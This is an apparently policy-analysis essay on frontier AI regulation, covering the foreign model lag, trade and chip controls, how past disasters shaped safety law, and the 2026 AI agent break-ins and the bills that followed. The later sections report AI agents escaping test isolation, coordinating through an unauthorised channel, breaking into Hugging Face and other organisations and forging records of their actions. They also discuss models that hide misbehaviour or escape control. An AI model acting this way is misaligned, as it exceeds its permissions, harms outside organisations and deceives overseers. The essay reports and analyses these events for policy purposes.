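Foreign models seem to be only months behind American ones. If they were years behind, customers would have no comparable foreign model to switch to, and r would be low. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. CAISI, the American testing center, judged that DeepSeek's V4 Pro model was about eight months behind in 2026 and that the gap was widening. But an independent index shows a roughly constant gap, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

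Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. For open-weight models from any country, Epoch AI estimates an average lag of four months since January 2026.

According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's *AI Index* went further and called the performance gap between the two countries "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. A small difference in scores can take months to make up, so the figures are less contradictory than they seem. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 was third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September.

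All these comparisons rely on benchmarks, which may make trailing developers look closer to the leaders than they are. *GLM-5.3*, an Interconnects analysis of the model of that name from the Chinese developer Z.ai, says that many laboratories buy training data to match the tests on which they are behind. It also says that the model probably has a narrower range of abilities than the best American models.

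The lag limits how long a purely domestic safeguard can prevent misuse. If American models refuse to help design a pathogen but an open-weight model can do so four months later, the safeguard has provided four months to prepare vaccines and surveillance. Loss of control is different because the most capable model may be the most dangerous one, regardless of what less capable models can do. If so, a rule in the country that hosts the leading developers covers the largest part of the risk.

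It's also unclear whether Chinese developers are more careless. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls the idea of a Chinese "wild west" largely a myth, and according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk. But one delayed release does not establish a low r, and once the weights are published, Z.ai can no longer control who uses the model.

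### The Brussels effect

Strict rules can also make foreign products safer. A company that wants to sell in a large market with strict rules may find it cheaper to follow those rules everywhere than to maintain two versions of its product. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the seat of the European Union's main institutions.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that parts of the EU's AI Act would spread in this way. They expected companies to follow EU rules abroad if the European market was too valuable to abandon, the rules were stricter than elsewhere, regulators were competent, customers would tolerate a higher price or lower quality, and making separate versions was expensive. They also expected other governments to copy the law. States within a country can copy each other too, as when New York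 adopted much of California's wording.

Developers are more likely to apply a safety measure worldwide when it is hard to remove for some customers. If a developer removes dangerous biology papers from the training data, it would have to train a second model to offer customers elsewhere a version that includes them. A filter that blocks dangerous questions is easy to switch off outside Europe. There is some sign that European rules have this effect on frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, although Meta refused.

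Market access gives a government much less power over models that a company uses only internally. If a developer trains a model abroad and uses it to do research or write software but never sells it, the developer loses no European customers by ignoring European rules on that model. Yet the model could still escape or sabotage the company's work. The government where the developer keeps its staff and computers can regulate such use, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce halt it. But that power does not extend abroad, so relocation would matter most for internal use. Market access also gives little power over a Chinese company that earns most of its money at home, or an anonymous user who has downloaded an open model.

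### How the Montreal Protocol prevented leakage

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 faced a similar problem. Governments agreed to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. If only some countries had made cuts, factories could have moved to the others and exported the gases back.

The treaty therefore required members to ban imports of CFCs from countries outside it. Later, it also required them to ban exports of CFCs to those countries and imports from them of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Members considered banning goods made using CFCs, such as circuit boards cleaned with them, but decided this was impractical. A country outside the treaty could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

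Poorer countries got ten more years to comply, and in 1990 members created a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for such help. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion, and every member of the United Nations now belongs to the treaty. Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade restrictions removed most of the advantage of staying out. As more countries joined, a country outside the treaty had fewer places to sell to, so the threat of restrictions grew stronger and members seldom had to impose them.

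Members could still cheat. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. The scientists could detect and locate the emissions because the gas shows up in air samples taken far from its source. A secret AI training run leaves no similar evidence.

In carbon models, leakage also falls steeply when the right countries join the policy. In one study from Chen and colleagues' review, the predicted leakage from European climate policy through lost competitiveness dropped from 28% to 3% if China took part. Frontier AI is concentrated in two countries, so an agreement between them would leave few places for the risk to move.

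### Could chip controls do the same job?

Advanced AI chips are an obvious candidate for trade restrictions, because only a few companies, in countries friendly to the United States, can make them or the machines that produce them. If controls stop foreign developers from expanding when American ones slow down, L falls. Halving it from 0.3 to 0.15 in the opening example would raise the net reduction in risk from 40% to 70%. Controls already seem to have some effect. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could trail by up to nine months under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

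The controls don't fully keep restricted chips from Chinese developers. Before the November limits on remote use, those developers could rent the chips in overseas data centers. That same month, the Commerce Department put seven firms on a trade blacklist, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company accused of helping supply restricted chips to China, according to Lau and colleagues. A House committee has passed the Chip Security Act, which would require ways to verify where advanced chips are. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* mentions three people charged with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China.

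Foreign suppliers could also replace American ones. The MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment, would give allies 150 days to adopt similar rules before the United States extended its own restrictions to foreign goods containing American technology, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

Even if no one could evade the chip controls, they would differ from the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, which a country could end by joining or complying. China cannot end the chip controls by adopting strict AI safety rules, so although the controls may limit what Chinese AI developers can do, they give the government no reason to regulate those developers. The controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would weaken any later threat to cut off supplies. With CFCs, by contrast, the search for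 substitutes helped to solve the problem.

The United States has not traded chips for safety measures either. It agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments. The United States could have offered those chips in return for incident reporting or outside testing of Chinese models.

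Selling chips would be a poor way to enforce such a bargain, since the buyer keeps them even if it breaks its promises. Rented computing power would work better because the supplier can cut it off. The November rule restricts that kind of rental, and a revised version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban China's remote access to the most advanced chips.

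## When have disasters produced safety rules?

Governments that neglect a danger for years sometimes legislate within months of a disaster. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), by the political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, notes that scholars now routinely trace new regulation to a crisis or scandal. This "tragedy narrative" is an alternative to the theory of regulatory capture. It implies that the shortage of AI rules may last only until the first serious accident, but many disasters change very little, and even the cases in which rules followed are more complicated than the narrative suggests.

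### Problems, proposals and politics

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that three processes run largely independently. Officials notice some problems and ignore others, specialists work out proposals, and the political mood shifts with elections and public opinion. Major change becomes likely when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so people who start drafting after one opens are often too late. Policy entrepreneurs keep a proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem has just become urgent, even if it is not the best solution.

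Disasters are one way that policy windows open. The political scientist Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, that causes harm or reveals a possible greater harm, and that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. Because the news reaches both together, nobody can quietly keep the problem off the agenda. Birkland's *After Disaster* compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) found that most such events change which issues dominate debate in their field, and that interest groups then try either to widen the issue or to contain it.

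His lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare compare hurricanes and earthquakes to illustrate why some disasters lead to talk of prevention and others do not. At congressional hearings on hurricanes, witnesses talked mainly about disaster relief, whether or not they were discussing a particular storm. Witnesses at earthquake hearings also talked mainly about relief when discussing a particular earthquake, but otherwise they talked about the federal programme for reducing earthquake damage. Seismologists and engineers argue for that programme between disasters, and hurricanes had no comparable group of experts. This suggests that the attention a disaster brings leads to prevention only if someone argues for it.

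### The elixir deaths and the 1938 drug law

Under the American food and drug law of 1906, companies could sell a new medicine without testing whether it was safe. In June 1933, Senator Royal Copeland, a former health commissioner of New York City, introduced a bill to replace the law. Cavers, who helped draft the bill, describes the five-year campaign that followed in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. The drafters did not propose that the government license medicines before sale, and Cavers thought such an ambitious plan would have had no chance in Congress.

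The bill's opponents usually tried to weaken it to a form they could accept, rather than defeat it. According to Cavers, they feared that defeating it would lose them their customers' goodwill and merely lead to another campaign. Makers of branded medicines wanted to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from seizing a mislabelled product in many places at once, and in 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 to limit the agency to one seizure unless the product was imminently dangerous. Apple growers, whose fruit carried traces of lead and arsenic from insecticide, wanted judges to be able to overrule the government's limits on poison. The Federal Trade Commission lobbied to keep control of advertising, and the bill failed in 1936 because of a dispute over this.

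Few people outside these industries knew about the bill. Cavers blames newspapers and magazines, many of which feared losing advertising. By his count, the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page only once in five years, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. National women's organisations were the bill's most persistent supporters.

In autumn 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against infections. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and had checked the mixture only for appearance, flavour and fragrance. The product killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. FDA inspectors tracked down almost all of the 240 gallons on the market, but their only legal ground for seizing it was its name, "Elixir Sulfanilamide", since an elixir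 must contain alcohol and this product did not. MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives* notes that the company would have committed no crime if it had called the product a "solution".

Even then, the lesson the public drew depended on who explained the deaths. AIHP's *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* describes how pharmacy trade magazines mostly blamed doctors or the manufacturer. The general press at first played down the story, partly by presenting the victims as black southerners with venereal disease, according to Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of a later book by Carpenter. The coverage changed after Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, distributed photographs of a six-year-old white girl whom the medicine had killed. FDA officials took reporters along on their search for the remaining bottles, and argued that the government should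 check every new drug before anyone could sell it.

Copeland put that idea into a short bill, which the Senate passed without debate in May 1938. Congress added a fuller version to the main bill, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed the combined law in June, eight months after the first deaths.

Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that Congress had settled most of the arguments by 1937 and that the deaths hastened the law. Cavers's account suggests that several disputes were still unresolved. In March 1938, months after the deaths, Congress left the regulation of advertising with the Federal Trade Commission. On 1 June the apple growers won the House vote on judicial review, though negotiators later softened the clause. Cavers believed that Congress would have passed some kind of law even without the deaths.

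The disaster's clearest effect was the clause on new drugs, which the drafters had thought politically impossible. Cavers doubted that any earlier version of the bill would have prevented the deaths. The bill already before Congress mattered because supporters could add the new clause to it while people were still paying attention.

### The Exxon Valdez

On 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The oil reached more than 1,000 miles of coast and killed an estimated 250,000 seabirds. Television showed the dying birds for weeks, and viewers could easily understand the cause, because the captain had been drinking and the reef was well charted.

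Members of Congress had been trying to pass a comprehensive law on oil spills since the mid-1970s. The House and Senate disagreed mainly about preemption, meaning whether a federal law should displace stricter state laws. Oil and shipping companies wanted one national limit on what they would owe, while Senator George Mitchell of Maine and his allies refused to override states that imposed unlimited liability. Congress had created a fund in 1986 to pay for spills, but had not authorised anyone to collect or spend the money.

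After the spill, the companies could no longer rely on the deadlock. They kept pressing for preemption and argued against requiring double hulls, which put a second layer of steel between the cargo and the sea, but they lost on both. The Oil Pollution Act let states keep stricter liability rules, required tankers to have double hulls by 2015 and put the fund into operation, with up to $1 billion available for each spill. Nobody in either chamber voted against the final version, which President George H. W. Bush signed in August 1990, nearly 17 months after the accident.

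Further spills helped keep attention on the issue. Three happened within about a day of one another in June 1989, in Rhode Island, the Delaware River and Texas. Another tanker fouled beaches in southern California the following February. Some of the effect attributed to the Exxon Valdez spill may therefore be due to the spills that followed it.

### Deepwater Horizon

The third case began on 20 April 2010, when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. Oil flowed from the well for 87 days. A federal court estimated the spill at about 134 million gallons, roughly 12 times the size of the Exxon Valdez spill.

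The Oil Pollution Act capped an offshore well operator's liability for damages at $75 million, on top of cleanup costs. BP agreed to pay more, but another company might not have. Senators introduced a bill to raise the cap to $10 billion only after the explosion. Opponents blocked attempts to pass it quickly, arguing that smaller drilling companies could not get insurance for that much and would have to leave the Gulf. In July, the House voted 209 to 193 to remove the cap. The Senate's leaders dropped their own bill in August because they lacked the votes, and Republicans won control of the House a few months later.

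The Interior Department responded by tightening its drilling safety rules, some of which a later administration loosened, and by breaking up the agency that oversaw drilling. Congress did not change the cap, and regulators have since raised it only in line with inflation. In 2012, Congress directed most of the fines from the spill to restoration and economic projects in the Gulf region. This fits Healy and Malhotra's finding about voters, since the fines paid for recovery rather than prevention.

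### Why did two disasters change the law and one change little?

| Disaster | Harm | Bill that already existed | Opponents' main move | Time to a new federal safety law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | 105 deaths | General food and drug bill, from 1933 | Accept a law but narrow it | 8 months |
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | 11 million gallons of oil | Spill liability bills, from the mid-1970s | Override state laws and avoid double hulls | 17 months |
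| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 11 deaths and 134 million gallons of oil | No mature bill to raise the cap | Warn that small firms would lose their insurance | None on the liability cap |

The amount of harm does not explain the difference, since Deepwater Horizon killed more people and spilled more oil than the Exxon Valdez. All three disasters were visible, but the elixir and Exxon Valdez disasters had simpler causes. Nobody could seriously dispute that the solvent in the elixir was poisonous. After Deepwater Horizon, BP, the rig's owner and the contractor that had cemented the well publicly blamed one another.

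Organised advocates were also in a stronger position in the first two cases. Women's groups and FDA officials had spent years on the drug bill, and Mitchell had spent years on oil spills. Environmental groups were just as active in 2010, but the proposal to raise the cap was new, and many people in the Gulf states depended on drilling for their jobs. When the government suspended deepwater drilling for several months, local politicians campaigned to restart it. Alaska depended on oil too, but stricter tanker rules were unlikely to stop production.

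Three cases are too few to show which condition matters most. They also make disasters seem more likely to produce new rules than they are, because two of them are famous for the laws that followed. A fairer test would list every serious accident in a field and count how many led to new rules. Birkland's comparison of four kinds of disaster comes closer to this, and he finds that disasters change what people discuss more reliably than they change the law.

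An AI accident could easily lack a clear cause. If an agent disabled a hospital's computers, the developer might blame the hospital's software supplier, the supplier might blame an intruder, and the evidence might be logs that only the developer has. The developer might also learn of the failure weeks before anyone else, which would give it time to prepare an explanation.

### Attention fades, and rules fit the last disaster

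The economist Anthony Downs described in 1972 how public interest in a problem typically rises with alarm, falls as people realise what a solution would cost, and then shifts to another problem. The economist Justin Gallagher (2014) measured such a decline in flood insurance. The number of policies in American communities rose by about 9% after a flood and returned to its earlier level within about nine years, although the chance of another flood had not changed.

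Political attention probably fades much faster. If it halves every six months, 40% remains after eight months, the time it took to pass the drug law, and 14% after 17 months. A draft completed before a disaster could save a year, and under this assumption four times as much attention would remain when it came to a vote. Before the flood of 1953, Dutch engineers had likewise drawn up plans to close off sea inlets.

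Legislators in a hurry also tend to write rules against the accident they have just seen. The Oil Pollution Act bars any ship that spilled more than a million gallons after 22 March 1989 from Prince William Sound, a clause clearly written for the Exxon Valdez. The same act set the $75 million liability cap that proved far too low for an offshore well 20 years later. The 1938 drug law required evidence that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked, even though Cavers had described the danger of useless medicines. Diabetics could die if they took Banbar, an extract of a harmless weed, instead of insulin.

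A law prompted by an AI cyberattack might similarly set strict rules for agents that use computers but none for models that help design pathogens. Drafting laws in calmer times reduces this problem because specialists can consider dangers that are not in the news.

### Overspending after September 11

Governments can also do too much after a shocking event. American spending on homeland security rose after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and by 2009 the increase came to about $75 billion a year. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart asked how many attacks the extra money would have to prevent to be worthwhile.

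If the spending costs C a year, removes a share R of the risk, and each attack would cause a loss of L, it breaks even when the number of attacks that would otherwise happen each year is

n = C / (R × L)

Suppose the spending removes 45% of the risk and each attack causes $100 million of damage, roughly what a successful car bomb in New York's Times Square might have done. The spending would then break even only if there would otherwise be 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day. Mueller and Stewart concluded that the spending was far out of proportion to the danger.

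The break-even point depends heavily on the size of the attack. If each attack caused a loss of $200 billion, about the scale of September 11, the spending would break even at five attacks every six years. If each caused a loss of $5 trillion, as a nuclear bomb in a large city might, it would break even at one attack every 30 years. Someone who thinks nuclear terrorism is that likely could defend the total, but only if much of it went toward keeping bombs and nuclear material out of terrorists' hands.

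The same shock produced both good and bad measures. In an earlier study of aviation security, Stewart and Mueller estimated that reinforced cockpit doors cost about $800,000 for each life they saved, while armed air marshals cost about $180 million. If saving a life is worth $10 million, the doors were well worth the money, but the marshals cost 18 times what they were worth. An alarmed government has trouble telling good measures from bad ones, because almost any measure looks reasonable to voters at such a time.

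### Will a smaller warning come first?

Wiener's point that societies cannot learn from the rarest disasters is weaker if smaller disasters come first. Many people expect a smaller AI accident, often called a warning shot, to persuade governments to act before a catastrophe. Smaller accidents are usually more common than larger ones. Suppose an AI accident that kills at least 50 people is 100 times as likely as one that kills at least 500,000. Then the chance that the first accident to kill at least 50 people also kills at least 500,000 is only 1 in 100. Companies also release imperfect systems long before those systems could cause a catastrophe, so we would expect many failures before then. The AI agents that broke into other companies' computers in 2026, for example, caused no catastrophe.

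A disaster can lead to new safety rules even when most of the harm happens elsewhere. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The FDA had used its powers under the 1938 law to keep the drug off the American market. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill for tighter control of medicines had nearly failed in Congress, but it became law in October 1962, three months after a newspaper reported how narrowly Americans had escaped. As Reason Foundation notes, the FDA used its success with thalidomide to win explicit authority to judge whether new drugs worked, which had little to do with the thalidomide case. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant also led to changes, though it caused no immediate deaths.

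However, the 1-in-100 calculation assumes that small and large accidents have the same causes and that their relative frequency stays constant. Both assumptions could be wrong for AI. A system that behaved well until it could escape, as in the Noema scenario, would cause no small accidents first. A terrorist who used a model to make a contagious pathogen might cause a very large disaster on the first attempt. The most dangerous abilities may also appear only in later models, and accidents with earlier, weaker models would then reveal little about those abilities.

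Companies might also respond to a warning by hiding the problem. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagined developers training their systems not to misbehave after early incidents. The visible incidents would stop, but nobody would know whether the systems had become safe or had only learned not to misbehave where people would notice. Officials might take the lack of incidents as proof that the warning had worked.

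People can also find a near miss reassuring. The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed that engineers and managers at NASA had come to accept damage to rubber seals on several space shuttle flights because each shuttle had returned safely. In 1986 a seal failed, destroying the shuttle Challenger and killing its crew of seven. In experiments by Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012), people were less willing to insure a house against floods after hearing that earlier storms had done no damage. They were more willing when the description stressed how easily the damage could have happened. As with the elixir deaths, people need someone to explain what a near miss means.

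Covid-19 shows that even a very deadly disaster may not lead to adequate preparation for the next one. It killed more than a million Americans, and biologists warned that a worse pandemic was possible. In September 2021, the White House proposed a $65 billion programme to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress provided only a small part of the money. Covid-19 may be a poor comparison for an AI accident, since it unfolded over years, its origin remained in dispute and the response divided the public. A sudden AI accident with a known cause would have a better chance of changing the law.

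Even an optimist should not rely too heavily on a warning before a catastrophe. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a warning comes and, if it comes, a 50% chance that it produces effective rules in time. Waiting for the warning then provides only 40% of the protection that the same rules would provide if they were already in force. Waiting also avoids the cost of rules against a danger that may never arise, which is a good reason to wait if the rules are expensive and the danger is doubtful. This is hardly a reason to delay drafting the rules, because drafting costs little and makes a warning more likely to produce effective rules in time.

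## What did the AI incidents of 2026 change?

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their own agents. These incidents were the first real test in AI of the idea that a warning leads to rules. At the start of December, Congress had still passed no law specific to AI catastrophes. But less than five months had gone by, which is too little time to refute the idea. Congress passed the 1938 drug law eight months after the disaster that prompted it, and the oil spill law 17 months after.

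### The break-ins

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July and began inside one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. These figures come from a 26 August review by the research groups Redwood Research and METR, as summarised in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. The reviewers found that some agents had forged records of their actions, though only on a small scale.

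Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during badly configured tests, some of which had taken place months earlier. Meta made a similar disclosure.

### What was already under way

Several measures that look like responses to the break-ins began before them. In early June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary federal review. Later that month, the government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use, then lifted the controls, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

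Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft, on 4 June, before the break-in. It already contained compulsory safety plans and the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On the same day, Trahan's office listed Illinois's frontier safety law among those the draft would bring under federal control, so Illinois's audit requirement was not a response to the break-in either. Public demand for rules also predated the break-in. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey from earlier in the year in which 65% of Americans, and 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

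The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft, was introduced in the House on 23 July, according to the legislative record in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026) reported the introduction that day in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Crowell & Moring gives a June date, which would put the bill before the break-in, but that date probably refers to the draft. The bill came ten days after the attack ended but only three days after OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers, so its drafters had little time to rewrite it in response.

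The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry is also weak evidence that the break-ins led to action because, according to Axios, it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. An official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

### What followed

| Date in 2026 | Response |
|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training of its latest models |
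| 31 August | Anthropic says it has halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks |
| Early September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation into OpenAI |
| 15 September | Ten House members ask their leaders to take up AI legislation immediately |
| 29 September | Trump and six technology companies sign a voluntary accord |
| 5 October | The New York City Council holds a hearing on AI risk |
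| 19 November | House members launch a caucus on AI safety |

The companies paused work that was valuable to them, although no law required them to. Their precautions did not end the problem. The Associated Press reported that in late September, OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites.

In the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord has no legal force, but it was a change for Trump, who had written two weeks earlier that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

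Besides the break-ins, warnings from people in the AI industry put pressure on him. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. An Anthropic researcher had also resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. These warnings came two months after the break-in and about two weeks before the accord, so they may have influenced the accord more than the break-in did.

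The new caucus has a clearer link to the incidents. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) cites the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins as a reason for Congress to understand the risks better. The caucus began with three co-chairs and 26 other members. Seven of the 26 are Republicans, which *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) describes as notable given the White House's opposition to regulation.

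The caucus plans to bring developers, independent experts and officials together to brief Congress after serious incidents, and to promote bills between incidents. Earthquake engineers did similar work in their field. The caucus cannot pass a bill or issue a subpoena, but its members include the sponsors of several competing bills, so it might help them agree on one.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

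The FRONTIER Act divides developers by size, and each larger group has all the duties of the smaller ones.

| Developer | Qualifies if, over the previous three years | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum size, but it must have begun training a model that uses more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | It had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan, hire a compliance auditor every year, and report regularly on risks from internal use |
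| Very large | It had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its precautions are good enough, with reports at least every six months |

Violations of most of these duties could cost up to $1 million a day. A developer would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened.

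The Hugging Face break-in shows the limits of that rule. It would probably have counted as a loss of control, which the bill makes reportable even during a test. But OpenAI did not know about its agents' attack for roughly a week, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. If the 72 hours began when OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers on 20 July, its report would have been due on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in. Regular outside checks on internal use might have helped more, because they do not depend on the developer noticing the problem.

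The emergency power would be strong. An order to halt a model would also cover later models trained largely on its outputs. A developer could demand a hearing and get a decision within 30 days. But except on constitutional grounds, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary of Commerce issued a final one, so a company might have to stop work for up to 45 days before a judge examined the evidence. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

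The bill also limits the government. The text printed by the U.S. House of Representatives makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Had officials given that reason for their June restrictions on Anthropic's models, the bill would have made them unenforceable. Developers would face a new risk of being shut down through this procedure, but the bill would protect them from improvised shutdowns.

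Another clause is harder to defend. It would make the licensed organisation that approved a developer's precautions immune from lawsuits if the developer's model caused a catastrophe, unless the organisation had committed wilful misconduct. The organisation could lose its licence, but an insurer that made the same mistake would have to pay claims.

### The dispute over preemption

The June draft would have barred states from specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years. Two technology trade groups supported it. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, opposed preemption, as did groups that campaign for AI safety. Brad Carson, the head of one such group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the existing minimum standard into a maximum. His group had begun running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home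 state before the draft came out. Lieu and his fellow co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

The July bill would displace fewer state laws, but it would do so permanently, although some reports in September still described a three-year limit. It covers only state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, and leaves states free to regulate how people use AI and to protect children. The text bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations", which leaves some doubt about whether it would displace existing laws, but the Office of Rep. Trahan says the clause is aimed at existing laws in California, New York and Illinois.

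The federal duties would be stricter than the state ones in some respects. Illinois can fine a repeat offender up to $3 million, while fines for a continuing violation of the FRONTIER Act could reach that amount in three days. The objection is mainly that if the federal rules proved too weak, states could no longer add to them, and no expiry date would force Congress to revisit them.

This dispute began before the break-ins. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By December 2026, Trahan had changed her position. According to Lau and colleagues, her rewritten bill would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, require more incident reporting, and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

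After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress likewise let states keep stricter liability rules. But Trahan rewrote the bill as her party was winning control of Congress, which may explain the change better than the incidents do.

### Rival bills

Several other proposals deal with the kind of accident that had just happened. The Stop Rogue AI Act, announced on 9 September, would have the government's standards institute develop guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents. Trahan's CLAIM Act and a bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would let people sue over hacking by agents. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, was largely drafted before the break-in and covers biological and chemical weapons as well as cyberattacks. The other three fit the pattern of legislators responding to a disaster with rules for that disaster.

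Other bills reflect deeper disagreements. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models. Senator John Kennedy wants every developer to have a "kill switch" but, unlike Lieu, would let the company control it. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar are revising a bill they introduced in 2023.

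### Why Congress did not act before the election

After the August recess, the House had only the week of 14 September in session before it left until after the November election. Speaker Mike Johnson cut that week a day short by cancelling Thursday's votes. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Kennedy thought an AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably afterwards too.

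Committee procedure made the shortage of time worse. The sponsors split the June draft into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House science committee approved its share in July, but the safety rules went to a different committee. In mid-September, Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December.

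More time would probably not have been enough, because the people who controlled the agenda did not want binding rules. Trump called the danger a "hoax" and said the government already had enough power over AI companies. Johnson said the companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. A moratorium is much stricter than the audits and incident reports in the FRONTIER Act, so his warning about China did not address that bill.

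Members of Congress who wanted rules disagreed about which ones. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that no bill had enough support to advance. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, opposed replacing state laws with a weak federal standard. Senator Thom Tillis disagreed with Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax but wanted the industry to write its own rules first.

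### How the break-ins compare with earlier disasters

The elixir and the Exxon Valdez spill did visible harm, whereas the Hugging Face break-in had no known casualties, and the public learned about it in stages between 16 July and 26 August. An event can still draw attention by revealing a possible greater harm, but only if people believe in that harm, and the president told the public not to believe in it.

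OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had carried out the attack, so nobody seriously disputed who was responsible. After Deepwater Horizon, by contrast, the companies involved argued over who was to blame. People could still disagree about the lesson of the break-in. Some saw it as a badly designed test that better engineering would fix, while others thought it showed that developers could not control their agents or even tell what the agents were doing.

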